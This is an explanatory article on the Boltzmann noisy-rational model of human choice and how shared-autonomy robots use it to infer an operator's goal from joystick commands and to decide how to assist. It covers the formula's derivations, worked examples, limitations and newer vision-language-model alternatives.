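# Noisy-rational models of people in human-robot interaction and shared autonomy

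## The noisy-rational model and how robotics came to use it

The noisy-rational model, or Boltzmann model, is a formula for the probability of each thing a person might do next, assuming that people mostly choose well and sometimes slip. Robots that help people, or that move and drive among them, use it constantly. Suppose someone with little use of their hands is steering a robot arm by joystick towards a table with two cups on it, and pushes the joystick left. To help, the robot's software has to work out which cup the person wants and forecast the next push, so that the arm moves with the person and not against them. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) describe a system of this kind that they built for grasping objects and for eating. They give two reasons to infer the goal from the joystick rather than have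 the person state it. People often choose from a continuum of goals, such as where exactly to set an object down or how big a bite to cut, and in earlier work they cite, having to spell out the goal made the collaboration worse.

### The formula

What links a person's wants to their actions is one line:

P(a) = exp(β Q(a)) / Σ exp(β Q(a′))

P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a. Q(a), the action value, is the total reward the person can expect from taking a now and acting well afterwards. Reward is a score for how good something is for the person, and cost is negative reward. exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The sum Σ runs over every action a′ open to the person at that moment, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality coefficient β is zero or greater and sets how strongly choices concentrate on the best action.

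Q depends on where the person is and what they want, so a push to the left has a different value for someone who wants the left cup than for someone who wants the right one. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, give a simple example in which a small drone shares a room with a person walking to a known spot. Q is minus the sum of the length of the person's next step and the straight-line distance left after it. A step straight toward the target therefore gives the highest Q, and a sideways step lowers Q by the length of the detour it causes.

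Suppose a person can take one of two routes, worth −1 and −2. At β = 1, the better route has weight exp(−1) = 0.368 and the worse one exp(−2) = 0.135, so the better route has probability 0.368 / 0.503, or 0.73. At β = 3, that probability rises to 0.95. At β = 0, the values have no effect and each route has probability 0.5. As β grows without limit, the better route's probability approaches 1.

For a given β, the probability depends only on the difference between the two values, so routes worth −101 and −102 also give 0.73. Changing the units of reward changes that difference. If the original two routes are scored as −2 and −4, β has to fall to 0.5 to keep the probability at 0.73. Pitis (2026) notes in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that data about choices can determine only the product of β and the scale of the reward. A β of 3 in one study and 1 in another therefore doesn't show which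 group of people chose better, unless both studies scored rewards in the same way.

### Single actions and whole paths

Many robots apply the formula to entire paths:

P(ξ) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Σ exp(β R(ξ′))

Here ξ is a path from start to finish, R(ξ) is the total reward collected along it, and the sum runs over all the paths the person could have taken. The two versions agree for a single choice between two routes but differ when the road forks more than once.

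*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) shows this with three equally good paths from A to B. Paths 1 and 2 share their first stretch and then split, while path 3 is separate from the start. A model that assigns probabilities to whole paths gives each one a third. A model that assigns them action by action gives 50% to path 3 and 25% each to paths 1 and 2, because the first fork has two equally good branches. Nothing about the person's preferences justifies this difference. The action-by-action model also gives the same paths different probabilities on the return trip from B to A. It favours paths with few forks, and when the paths aren't equally good, the best one may not be the most probable.

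The trouble lies in Q, which scores a branch by the best path beyond it and ignores how many good paths there are. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a variant in which Q assumes that the person will go on choosing noisily later, but that doesn't help here, since all three paths are worth the same. What does help is to credit a branch for the number of good continuations it holds. The shared branch then draws two thirds of the probability, and each path is back to one third. (Soft value iteration, the usual way to compute this, comes up in the next section.)

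In practice the difference can be modest. Ziebart and colleagues tested both versions on 7,403 taxi trips held out from training. On average, the route that the path version rated most likely shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3% for the action version. Roboticists still use both versions. Fisac and colleagues apply the model to single steps, while Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, apply it to full trajectories of a robot arm.

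### From actions back to goals

So far the formula has run forwards, from a goal to a forecast of actions. Bayes' rule turns it round:

P(g | a) = P(a | g) P(g) / Σ P(a | g′) P(g′)

P(g) is the robot's belief, before the action, that the person's goal is g. P(a | g) is the Boltzmann probability of the observed action if g were the goal, and the sum covers all candidate goals. The result, P(g | a), is the robot's updated belief, and computing it is called goal inference.

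In the cup example, suppose that a push towards the cup the person wants is always worth −1 and a push towards the other cup −2, that β is 1, and that the robot starts with a belief of 0.5 in each cup. One push to the left has probability 0.73 if the person wants the left cup and 0.27 if they want the right, so the belief in the left cup rises to 0.73. A second push left raises it to 0.88 and a third to 0.95. With β at 3, a single push would raise it to 0.95. β therefore sets both how much the person's behaviour varies in a forecast and how strongly each action changes the robot's belief during inference. If β is too high, the robot becomes confident about what the person wants from too little evidence.

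To predict the next push, the robot averages the predictions for each goal, weighted by its belief in that goal. After two pushes left, the chance of another is 0.88 × 0.73 plus 0.12 × 0.27, or about 0.68. That is lower than the 0.73 it would predict if it were certain of the more likely cup, since the person may want the other one.

The same calculation works for unknowns other than a destination. If the robot doesn't know how much a driver dislikes left turns, it can hold a belief over the possible weights of that dislike and update it in the same way. Inverse reinforcement learning is the general method of using examples of a person's behaviour to estimate the reward they seem to pursue, and goal inference is its simplest case.

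### Where the formula came from

The older of the formula's two origins is in the psychology of choice. In 1959 Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on which other options are available. If someone chooses tea twice as often as coffee, then adding juice may make them choose both less often, but they should still choose tea twice as often as coffee. It follows that every option has some positive desirability, and that people choose it with a probability equal to its share of the total desirability. Luce's rule doesn't specify how desirability relates to reward. Bobu and colleagues, who retrace this history, note that making desirability the exponential of reward gives what psychologists call the Luce-Shepard rule, which becomes the Boltzmann model when the options are trajectories.

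Pitis gives a short argument for using an exponential, which also goes back to Luce. Suppose the odds between two options depend only on the gap d between their values, and write those odds as ψ(d). With three options, the odds of the first over the third must equal the odds of the first over the second times the odds of the second over the third. So ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂), and the only increasing functions that satisfy this are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd). The argument needs at least three options, because with only two, any increasing function would do. Pitis offers it as a rule for how an artificial agent should choose, and it doesn't establish whether people's choices satisfy the premise.

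Another derivation assumes that a person adds an independent random error to the value of each option and picks the highest total. With three or more options, this satisfies Luce's condition only if the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, and the result is then the Boltzmann formula. Other error distributions give other models of noisy choice. In its list of the Boltzmann model's limits, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that marketing researchers widely use such random-utility models, and that they are just as plausible on their face.

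Cognitive scientists used the formula to explain how people guess each other's goals. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that an observer has a rough model of sensible planning, which includes Boltzmann choice, and uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from actions to goals. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe had already used one such model in an earlier paper, *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, both to infer a goal and to predict behaviour in new surroundings. In the 2009 study, 16 people watched dots, which the experimenters introduced as aliens, move through small mazes with three lettered goals. At each pause, they rated how likely each goal was.

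One comparison from that experiment shows how the inference works. When a dot moves around the end of a solid wall, its path so far is consistent with heading for either A or B. If the wall has a gap, the same path is evidence against B, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. The participants drew that conclusion, and the model's inferences agreed.

A version of the model in which the goal never changes correlated with people's ratings at 0.82, and a version that allowed a change of mind reached 0.97. A crude rule that looked only at the dot's latest move reached 0.96, so most trials didn't require the full model. The fixed-goal version fitted best with β at 0.5 and the other with β at 2, although the dots and the viewers were the same. Without a way to represent a change of mind, detours in the fixed-goal version could only be treated as noise. A low β can therefore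 mean either that the person is erratic or that the model is missing something, and robotics later used the second reading as "model confidence".

The participants in Baker and colleagues' experiments only watched, so the close fit supports the formula as an account of how people interpret behaviour, at least in simple mazes. The experiments don't test the claim a robot relies on, that people choose their own actions this way.

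The model's other source is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues developed. They had GPS traces of more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and wanted to infer what the drivers cared about, such as road types, speed, number of lanes and turns. This problem is far from having a unique solution. A reward of zero everywhere makes any route optimal, and when drivers behave imperfectly, many distributions over routes produce the same averages, such as miles of interstate or left turns per trip.

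Ziebart and colleagues resolved this with the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out distribution among all those that match the averages in the data. Spread is measured by entropy, −Σ P log P. Any other choice would add a preference between routes that the data don't justify. Calculus shows that maximising entropy while holding the average reward fixed requires log P(ξ) to equal β R(ξ) plus a constant for every path, where β is the multiplier that enforces the constraint. Exponentiating both sides gives the path formula. (Ziebart and colleagues don't write a separate β, because the weights they learn for the road features already set the scale.) The derivation is exact when each action has a certain result, as a turn onto a street does. For actions with uncertain results, they used an approximation.

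Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, later applied the same principle to a person who is content with a choice that, on average, falls within some margin of the best reward available. The most spread-out behaviour that fits this description is again Boltzmann choice, and a wider margin means a lower β. Roboticists had already combined the two lines of work by then. In 2018, Fisac and colleagues credited both maximum entropy and cognitive science for the formula they used for their drone.

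### Why it suited robots

Much of the appeal was convenience. Once a designer has a reward, β is the only number left to set.

The model also never gives an action zero probability. Jeon and colleagues note that as β goes to infinity, each choice becomes a hard constraint on what the person can want. A single slip of the thumb towards the wrong cup would then rule out the right cup permanently, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a goal's probability once it has reached zero. With a moderate β, a slip does limited damage. In the example above, one push to the right after two to the left takes the belief in the left cup from 0.88 back to 0.73, and the next push left restores it.

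The model also needs little data. If someone puts a bottle between the arm and the left cup, a model that includes the person's goal predicts a detour round the bottle without examples of one, whereas a model that has only learned joystick patterns needs examples. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, measured this kind of advantage in simulated traffic, where a robot car had to merge ahead of another driver who would make room for it. A learner that assumed the driver was maximising a reward, and only had to estimate the reward's weights, needed the least data. A neural network that learned to predict the driver's moves from data collected in advance did not appear to improve.

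That result is weaker support for the Boltzmann model than it looks, because the simulated driver maximised a reward of the assumed form exactly, with no noise and no β. The test favours the idea that a reward underlies behaviour, which other models share. When Swamy and colleagues changed the driver so that the assumptions were wrong, the reward-based method still did well, partly because its wrong predictions happened to combine well with short-horizon planning.

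### What the model takes for granted

Someone has to supply the reward in the formula. Fisac and colleagues assume that the robot already has a suitable one, which designers either wrote down or learned from earlier demonstrations. Javdani and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, with a cost that stays constant while the robot's hand is far from a target and falls as it gets close, and they say it is by no means the best possible. Assuming a suitable reward also means assuming that the list of goals includes the one the person wants. If the person at the joystick wants the sugar bowl, the robot cannot infer this, because it can only divide probability between the two cups. Javdani and colleagues also assume that the person sticks to one goal throughout, the restriction that did worst in the maze experiments.

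The formula treats mistakes as random choices among the available actions, with worse mistakes less likely, but people's mistakes often follow habits. Cundy and Filan describe a person crossing a city who chooses between walking and taking a taxi because both have worked before, and who never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle, though it might be fastest. An algorithm that doesn't account for the habit could infer that this person likes sitting in taxis. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) argues that noise on single actions also fails to capture mistakes in someone's goals or plans. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) makes a smaller change, keeping the formula but letting β vary with the situation, so that errors can be more common in some situations than in others.

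The sum in the denominator needs the right list of options. Suppose there are two equally good ways round an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right, so that each gets a probability of 0.5. Bobu and colleagues add two more paths on the right, almost identical to the first, and the probability of going left falls to 0.25, although neither the person nor the obstacle has changed. Such near-duplicates are common in robotics because an arm can move along a continuum of slightly different trajectories. The problem follows from Luce's premise about the other options, and Pitis, who builds on that premise, names near-duplicates as the main case in which not to use the formula. Often nobody sees the list of options. A person who demonstrates a movement is choosing from options that exist only in the designer's model, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about them can spoil what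 the robot infers.

Lastly, the basic model assumes the person acts as if the robot weren't there. The walker in Fisac and colleagues' room doesn't react to the drone, and the joystick user in Javdani and colleagues' system steers without considering the robot's help. This may do little harm with a light drone, because a person who steps aside only makes a collision less likely. Traffic is harder, because a driver who sees a car edging in may brake or close the gap, and the robot's forecast has to cover both. Swamy and colleagues made the opposite assumption, which they call very strong, and gave their simulated driver full knowledge of the robot's plan.

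## Inferring an operator's goal from joystick commands

The two-cup example used an assumed cost to the person for a push in the wrong direction. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) calculates this cost from a cost function for each goal, as does the longer 2017 paper. In the 2015 experiment, people moved a robot arm with two joysticks, one for the horizontal plane and one for height, to pick up a canteen, a block or a glass. The software had a list of the three objects and had to infer from the joysticks which one the person wanted.

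### From a cost to a probability for each command

Let x be the position of the robot's hand, u a command and g a goal. C_g(x, u) is the immediate cost of command u for someone at x who wants g, and x′ is the position to which that command alone would take the hand. The method computes two further quantities:

S_g(x, u) = C_g(x, u) + V_g(x′)

V_g(x) = −(1/β) log Σ exp(−β S_g(x, u))

S_g(x, u) is the cost of the command plus the cost of everything after it. V_g(x) is a soft minimum of these costs over all the commands available at x, computed with a sum, or with an integral for a joystick, which can point in any direction. If one command has a much lower cost than the rest, V is almost exactly that cost. If several commands share the lowest cost, V is lower than that cost because there is more than one good way to continue from x.

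V at one position depends on V at the next, so the computer starts from the end of the task and works backwards a step at a time. This is soft value iteration. It gives the same result as adding up exp(−β × cost) over every possible path, without having to list the paths. The probability of a command is then

P(u | x, g) = exp(−β [S_g(x, u) − V_g(x)])

This is the Boltzmann formula with −S as the action value. S now accounts for later choices through a soft minimum, which corrects the error in the earlier example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. Suppose β is 1 and every route has a total cost of 2, half of it before the second fork. At the second fork, two continuations each have a cost of 1, so V there is 1 − log 2, or about 0.31. The shared branch therefore has S = 1.31 and the separate route has S = 2, which gives the shared branch its two thirds of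 the probability.

The equations in Javdani and colleagues have no separate β, which is equivalent to setting β to 1 and letting the size of the costs determine how noisy the modeled operator's choices are.

To update the belief over goals, the software multiplies the probabilities of all the commands so far and applies Bayes' rule:

P(g | u₁, …, u_t) ∝ P(g) × P(u₁ | x₁, g) × … × P(u_t | x_t, g)

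The sign ∝ means "proportional to".

An object usually allows many grasps, any of which will do for someone who wants it. In one illustration, Javdani and colleagues give a ball 16 possible hand poses. They run the calculation for each pose and combine the results with another soft minimum, this time over poses. The formula weights each pose by how easy it is to reach from the hand's present position, regardless of what the earlier commands suggested. In the model, the person can therefore switch grasps at any moment but always wants the same object.

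### Making it fast enough for a real arm

Soft value iteration is practical on a small grid, but a robot hand has three position coordinates and three orientation coordinates. Dividing each into 50 steps gives about 16 billion cells for each goal. Javdani and colleagues avoid the grid by using an approximation from Dragan and Srinivasa's *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013). Dragan and Srinivasa had already derived it in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012).

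The hard part is the integral of exp(−C(ξ)) over all paths ξ between two points. Most of its value comes from paths close to the cheapest one, ξ*. At ξ* the slope of the cost is zero, because any small change to the path makes it dearer, so to second order the cost rises around ξ* like the sides of a bowl. A matrix of second derivatives, H, describes how steep the bowl is. Replacing the true cost with this bowl turns the integrand into a bell curve, and the integral of a bell curve has an exact formula:

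∫ exp(−C(ξ)) dξ ≈ exp(−C(ξ*)) × √((2π)^k / |H|)

Here k is the number of coordinates that describe a path, and |H| is the determinant of H. If the cost is quadratic, H is constant and the square root has no effect on the comparison between goals. What remains is

P(path so far | g) ≈ exp(−[C(start→now) + C*(now→g) − C*(start→g)])

where C* is the cost of the cheapest path between two points. The bracket measures a detour. It is the extra amount the person will have paid on reaching g, even if they do everything right from now on, compared with going there directly. A goal becomes unlikely when the path so far would be a wasteful way to reach it. For single commands, the same approximation lets the software replace the soft minimum in V with an ordinary one.

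The quadratic approximation is centred on a single lowest-cost path. If there are two good ways round an obstacle, it ignores one of them, and it gives a goal no extra credit for having several good routes to it. The cost function that Javdani and colleagues use isn't quadratic, so for their robot a constant H is only a convenient assumption.

That cost depends only on the distance d between the hand and a target pose. The cost per unit time is a constant c when d is greater than a threshold δ, and it falls linearly to zero as the hand moves from δ to the target. If the hand moves straight to the target at speed v, the total remaining cost is c(d − δ/2)/v outside δ and cd²/(2δv) inside it. The computer only has to evaluate one short expression for each target, and the 2017 system could run at 50 Hz.

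This cost determines what the robot treats as evidence. Far from a target, a full-speed push lasting a short time Δ adds an unnecessary cost of cΔ(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the push and the direct line to the target. The unnecessary cost is zero for a push straight at the target, cΔ for one at right angles and 2cΔ for one directly away. The robot therefore cannot distinguish two distant objects in the same direction, however long the person pushes. Within δ of a target, the same push adds less unnecessary cost, and at δ/2 it adds half as much as it does far away, so small corrections just before a grasp have little effect on the robot's belief.

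Dragan and Srinivasa tested the detour rule on recordings of eight people who steered a robot arm with their own body movements, tracked by a camera. Each person had to grasp whichever of two objects was farther away at the start. A simpler rule, which always picks the object nearest to the hand, tended to become correct only near the end of the movement. The detour rule was correct for a significantly larger share of the time. The task put the simpler rule at a disadvantage, because that rule would usually be correct from the start if people wanted the nearer object. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that a fair mix of nearer and farther targets would raise the simpler rule's share of correct time by almost 50 percentage points, but that the detour rule would still be correct for more of the time.

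Dragan and Srinivasa also looked for layouts where the detour rule fails, and found a very ordinary one. Suppose one cup stands 10 cm straight ahead and another 20 cm ahead on the same line. The person wants the near cup, and halfway there the hand has drifted 2 cm to the side. The drift adds 0.77 cm to the path to the near cup but only 0.52 cm to the path to the far one, so the rule favours the far cup. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest using a prior that gives closer goals higher probability in such cases. They have no quick fix for the other failures they found, because those come from wrong assumptions about how people steer. For example, some participants moved the arm one joint at a time, which a cost function based on path length treats as a series of detours.

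### When the robot's own motion counts as evidence

The detour formula uses only the hand's starting position, its current position and the cost of the path between them. This works while the person does all the steering, but it becomes a problem once the robot helps, because the robot then determines part of the path.

Suppose the robot's belief in cup A is 0.6, and it moves the hand 10 cm towards A while the person's hands are off the joystick. Suppose also that the hand ends up exactly as far from B as before. This is a 10 cm detour for someone who wants B and no detour for someone who wants A. If 10 cm has a cost of 1 and β is 1, the odds on A rise by a factor of 2.7 and the belief goes from 0.6 to 0.80. Another move like it takes the belief to 0.92. The robot is now almost sure of what began as a weak guess, although the person has done nothing. If the guess was wrong, the person has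 to correct both the motion and the belief. Javdani and colleagues call this positive feedback, and point out that the shortcut of looking only at the start and the current position is common in earlier work.

They address this by scoring only the person's commands. In the product of probabilities above, each factor is the probability of the joystick command u_t given the hand's position x_t, regardless of how the hand got there. In the example, the robot's two moves would add no factors, so the belief would stay at 0.6. In a trial that Javdani and colleagues illustrate, the estimated probabilities stayed the same while the arm moved without user input. They changed only when the user pushed the joystick forward and then to the left.

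The remedy keeps the robot's motion out of the evidence, but that motion can still change what the person does. The model assumes that people steer as they would without help. One user in Javdani and colleagues' study never pushed the joystick along one axis during the assisted trials, because the robot always handled movement in that direction. Dragan and Srinivasa found goals harder to predict when the assistance was more aggressive, since people then steered less precisely. In the 2013 paper, they list this loop between prediction and behaviour among the open problems of shared control.

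### How the assumed β sets the waiting time

A robot that scores commands correctly must still decide how much weight to give each one as evidence. Suppose two cups, A and B, are placed symmetrically on either side of the hand, and the person gives a series of commands short enough to keep the hand near the middle. Each command has a cost 0.5 higher if the goal is B than if it is A. By symmetry, the possible commands have the same range of costs for both cups, so the normalising terms V_A and V_B are equal and cancel. Each command therefore multiplies the odds on A by exp(0.5β).

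Starting from even odds, five commands at β = 1 multiply the odds of A by exp(2.5), or 12.2, which raises the belief in A to 0.92. At β = 0.2, the same commands multiply the odds by exp(0.5), or 1.65, and the belief reaches only 0.62. If the robot starts to help when its belief passes 0.9, it needs five commands at β = 1 and 22 at β = 0.2. The assumed β therefore determines how soon the robot can start to help, even when the person behaves the same way.

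A high β makes the robot more responsive, but also overconfident if people's commands are noisier than it assumes. If β = 0.2 describes people's behaviour and the robot assumes β = 1, then after five commands towards A it acts on a belief of 0.92 when the evidence justifies only 0.62. It would help with the wrong cup in 38% of such cases.

The formula also treats every command as a separate choice. At 50 Hz, a push lasting half a second supplies 25 commands, although the person decided only once. If they misjudged the direction, the software counts that one mistake as 25 independent choices and assigns much too high a probability to the wrong cup. A lower β, or a lower cost per command, compensates for this repetition. A well-tuned β may therefore depend as much on the sampling rate as on how carefully people steer, which is another reason not to compare β between systems.

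### What replaced the formula in 2025 and 2026

In *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) sort methods of intent inference into three families. Probabilistic methods maintain a belief over goals, data-driven methods learn to map behaviour directly to intention, and model-based methods, such as inverse reinforcement learning, rely on an explicit model of how people act. Boltzmann goal inference belongs to both the probabilistic and model-based families.

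In the late 2010s, Jain and Argall developed an intent recognition method for a six-jointed assistive arm, which people operated with a joystick or a sip-and-puff device, a tube that turns breaths into commands. The method scores the person's commands with the Boltzmann formula and can combine them with other cues, such as the distance from the gripper to each object, in one Bayesian update. The belief after each update becomes the prior for the next. Extra cues help when commands are sparse, as they are with the sip-and-puff device. But when the robot assists, its own movement towards an object shortens the distance and so strengthens its belief that the person wants that object. Distance also overlaps with the commands, since a push towards a cup brings the gripper closer to it, so multiplying the two probabilities counts some of the evidence twice.

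Newer systems mostly drop the Boltzmann likelihood, more because someone has to list the goals before using the equations above than because of how people choose.

*CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) replaces both the list of goals and the likelihood with GPT-4o, a vision-language model, which is a neural network trained on images together with text. The model first proposes things the person might want to do in the scene, such as pouring pasta into a pan. It then picks one of these proposals based on a series of recent camera images, with the gripper highlighted and an arrow showing its movement. Several copies of this request run in parallel, and the robot offers help only if enough of the answers agree. The person confirms or rejects the offer with a key press. The share of matching answers replaces the belief, but it measures how consistent the model is, so a model that misreads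 the scene in the same way every time will look confident.

Thirteen able-bodied people completed 88.9% of household-style tasks with two to five steps when they used Casper. They completed 76.4% with no assistance and 45.0% with a recursive Bayesian baseline of the kind Jain and Argall used. The baseline in that study relied on the distance between gripper and object. In an offline test on recorded movements, Liu and colleagues also tried a version that scores joystick input with the Boltzmann formula, and it did about as well on average as the version that used distance alone. Casper beat both in that test, by more than 10% even without the highlighting and arrows.

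The Bayesian baselines typically erred by choosing whatever the gripper was approaching. In one case the gripper moved closer to a box of sweetener on its way to a pan, and the baseline inferred that the person wanted to pour pasta into the box. The fault seems to lie in the prior, P(g), rather than the likelihood. The prior can include common sense about which goals are plausible, but a robot that treats the box and the pan as equally likely beforehand uses none. With a prior of 0.9 on the pan and the numbers used above, it would take five commands towards the box at β = 1 to make the box the favourite. A vision-language model could supply the prior, which the robot would then update from the joystick commands. None of the systems that Liu and colleagues compared works this way, so we can't tell from their results how much of Casper's advantage would remain against one that did.

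GUIDER also does without a prepared list of goals, but it keeps a score for each candidate and updates it continuously. Contreras, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Human Intent Prediction for Mobile Manipulation*, designed it for an arm on a mobile base. While the person drives, GUIDER projects the base's current velocity 5, 10 and 30 seconds ahead and raises the score of places on the map where the projected path meets something to interact with. On arrival, it finds objects in the camera image, checks whether the gripper could hold them, and gives each one a starting score. As the gripper moves, each score p changes by

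Δp = (growth − decay) × Δt

Growth is larger for close objects, decay is larger for distant ones, and moving away from an object reduces its growth and increases its decay. Contreras and colleagues set the constants by experiment. The method does not use β or Bayes' rule, and nothing makes the scores add up to one. If the small terms for speed and acceleration are ignored, the constants imply that an object's score rises only when the gripper is within about 22 cm of it. Beyond that distance, the score falls even if the gripper is heading straight for the object. A Boltzmann model would treat a direct approach as evidence that the object is the goal at any distance.

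Contreras and colleagues had five people each do five tasks in a simulator. They measured stability, the share of time a prediction stays correct after it first becomes correct. For driving, GUIDER's median stability was 93–100%, depending on the task, compared with 60–100% for an earlier Bayesian method. For grasping, it was 94–100%, compared with 69–100% for a learned predictor of the arm's motion.

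Kenny, Contreras and colleagues (2026) then ran the grasping part of *GUIDER* on recordings from a real arm. One operator made tea, fetched medicine and packed a bag, in 20 steps altogether. The right object was among GUIDER's candidates in all 20, which is a weaker result than ranking it first. GUIDER took 3.7 seconds on average to settle on the right object, and 96.4% of its predictions after that were correct. That share was lowest, at 67.4%, for a tea bag lying among similar ones. In three steps the right object ranked first from the start, so GUIDER had identified it from the camera image before the gripper moved.

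In both studies the operator steered without help and GUIDER analysed the recordings afterwards. The growth rule uses the gripper's motion, whether the operator or the robot causes it. If the robot were assisting, its own movement towards an object would raise that object's score. Javdani and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring only the operator's commands. GUIDER would need some way to subtract the robot's share of the motion, and neither study tests one.

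In the most recent of these methods, *I See What You Want* (Jia, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model describes in words what the operator is doing and why, without using a list of candidate goals. It was trained on 5,500 recorded robot episodes. Given four moments from the recent video and a list of completed actions, it might write that the operator is picking up an apple to put it on a plate. To carry on alone, a robot needs to know that the apple goes on the plate, and a belief over objects to grasp doesn't include this. The model learns to go directly from images to a description of the goal, so it never computes how probable a movement would be if the goal were something else.

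Jia and colleagues compared the model's descriptions with the correct ones using a standard measure of similarity in meaning, on which identical sentences score 1. The model scored 0.825 for the action and 0.821 for the purpose, while the best of six other models scored 0.581 and 0.564. When they matched each description against all the labels in the test set, the right action was among the ten closest 76.59% of the time and the right purpose 78.77%. For actions and purposes that were not in the training data, similarity dropped to 0.726 and 0.717.

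The model already scored 0.776 on both measures at the first instant of an action, before there was any movement to interpret, and rose only to 0.855 and 0.849 near the end. Most of its success therefore comes from the scene and from what the operator has already done. That information is useful when the table offers one obvious next step. When two cups are equally plausible targets, only the movement can show which one the operator wants, and an average over thousands of varied episodes is weak evidence of how well the model handles such cases.

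Jia and colleagues' model takes about 0.7 seconds to make a prediction on a consumer graphics card, while the 2017 system took 20 milliseconds per update. They acknowledge that the model lacks calibrated confidence estimates, so its users can't reliably tell when to trust it. In their trials on a real robot arm, the operator had to approve each predicted purpose before the robot took over.

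## Choosing how to help when the goal is uncertain

A robot with a belief over a person's goals still has to decide how to move. If it assigns a probability of 0.6 to the left cup and 0.4 to the right, it could head for the left cup, wait for more evidence, or make a movement that is useful for both. Blending picks the most probable goal and mixes the robot's command for that goal with the person's. Hindsight optimisation chooses the movement with the lowest expected remaining cost across all the goals.

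### Blending

In blending, the arm executes a weighted average of two commands:

a_out = w × a_robot + (1 − w) × a_person

The authority weight w is 0 when the person has full control and 1 when the robot does. Most systems raise w as they become more confident about the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa showed in 2013 that several older schemes are special cases of this approach. For example, if a robot takes over once its confidence in the goal passes a threshold, w jumps from 0 to 1 at that point.

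Javdani and colleagues point out two weaknesses of blending the person's commands with the robot's. The average of two good commands can be a bad one, and nothing checks it before the arm executes it. If the person steers left round a bottle and the robot's planner steers right, the average may send the arm straight into the bottle. Blending also gives little help until one goal is clearly more likely than the others, which on a cluttered table may not happen until the hand has almost arrived.

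### Hindsight optimisation

Javdani and colleagues instead treat the person's goal as a hidden part of the robot's situation. Their framework is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for planning when the planner cannot see everything that matters. An exact solution would have to account for everything the robot might learn later, which is intractable for an arm that moves continuously. They therefore use an approximation:

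Q(b, u, a) = E_g[Q_g(x, u, a)] = Σ b(g) Q_g(x, u, a)

Here b(g) is the robot's belief in goal g, x is the position of the hand, u is the person's command and a is the robot's action. Q_g is the total remaining cost if the goal is g, so the robot looks for the action with the lowest Q. If a goal allows several grasps, Q_g uses the one with the lowest cost to reach.

With the distance-based cost from the previous section, each distant goal pulls the hand towards it with a strength equal to the robot's belief in that goal, and the robot follows the sum of the pulls. Suppose two equally likely cups stand 30 cm ahead, one 10 cm to the left and one 10 cm to the right. The sideways pulls cancel, but the forward pulls add up to 95% of the pull of a single known goal, so the robot can move forward without knowing which cup the person wants.

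If the hand is directly between the cups and the robot assigns them equal probability of being the goal, their pulls cancel and the robot waits. As the probability p of one cup rises above 0.5, the pull towards that cup grows as 2p − 1, so in this position the method behaves much like blending. The robot adds its motion to the person's command and never scales the command down, but the person has to push against an unwanted movement to stop it.

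### Why it never acts to gather information

An exact solution would look for the one plan, π, that does best on average over the goals. Hindsight optimisation finds the best plan for each goal separately and averages their costs:

exact: V(b) = min_π E_g[cost of π if the goal is g]

hindsight: V(b) = E_g[min_π (cost of π if the goal is g)]

The second value is never higher than the first, because it is calculated as if the robot could choose a plan after learning the goal. In effect, the robot assumes it will know the goal at the next time step. Under that assumption, an action that only helped it learn the goal would be a waste of time.

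A robot that valued information might move its hand to a spot where people who want different cups would push in very different directions, then observe which way the user pushes. Javdani and colleagues argue that their robot doesn't need to do this because people steer all the time, which provides the information anyway. They also cite earlier work suggesting that people get frustrated when a machine keeps asking them for answers. The first argument is weaker when people let go of the joystick, which some did in the experiments.

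To compute Q_g, the robot also needs a forecast of the person's later commands. It could sample them from the Boltzmann model or use the most likely ones. Javdani and colleagues assumed in their experiments that the person would stop giving input and the robot would finish alone. This gives a short formula for Q_g and prevents a bad forecast of later commands from distorting the choice of action.

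Goal inference has no such protection, because b(g) still comes from the Boltzmann model. In an earlier example, the same five commands produced a belief of 0.92 at β = 1 and 0.62 at β = 0.2. With the hand between the cups, the robot would help at 84% of full strength under the first belief and 24% under the second. A wrong cost function would harm both the robot's interpretation of the person's commands and its choice of its own, since it uses the person's assumed cost for both.

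### Grasping and feeding

In the 2015 grasping experiment, Javdani and colleagues gave both methods the same goal inference, so any difference came from how the robot acted on its belief. Ten people with experience in robotics picked up each of the three objects once with each method. The blending method based its confidence on the hand's distance from an object. Confidence stayed at zero until the hand came within a set distance, then rose as the hand got closer.

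People finished faster with hindsight optimisation (p = 0.006, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large by chance alone) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021), but they felt less in control (p = 0.007). When rating their preference from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimisation), they averaged 2.9. They also rated blending higher as a system they would like to use, 4.9 out of 7 against 4.1. Neither preference was statistically significant, and ten people are too few to tell a real preference from chance. One participant who had become faster with practice still disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

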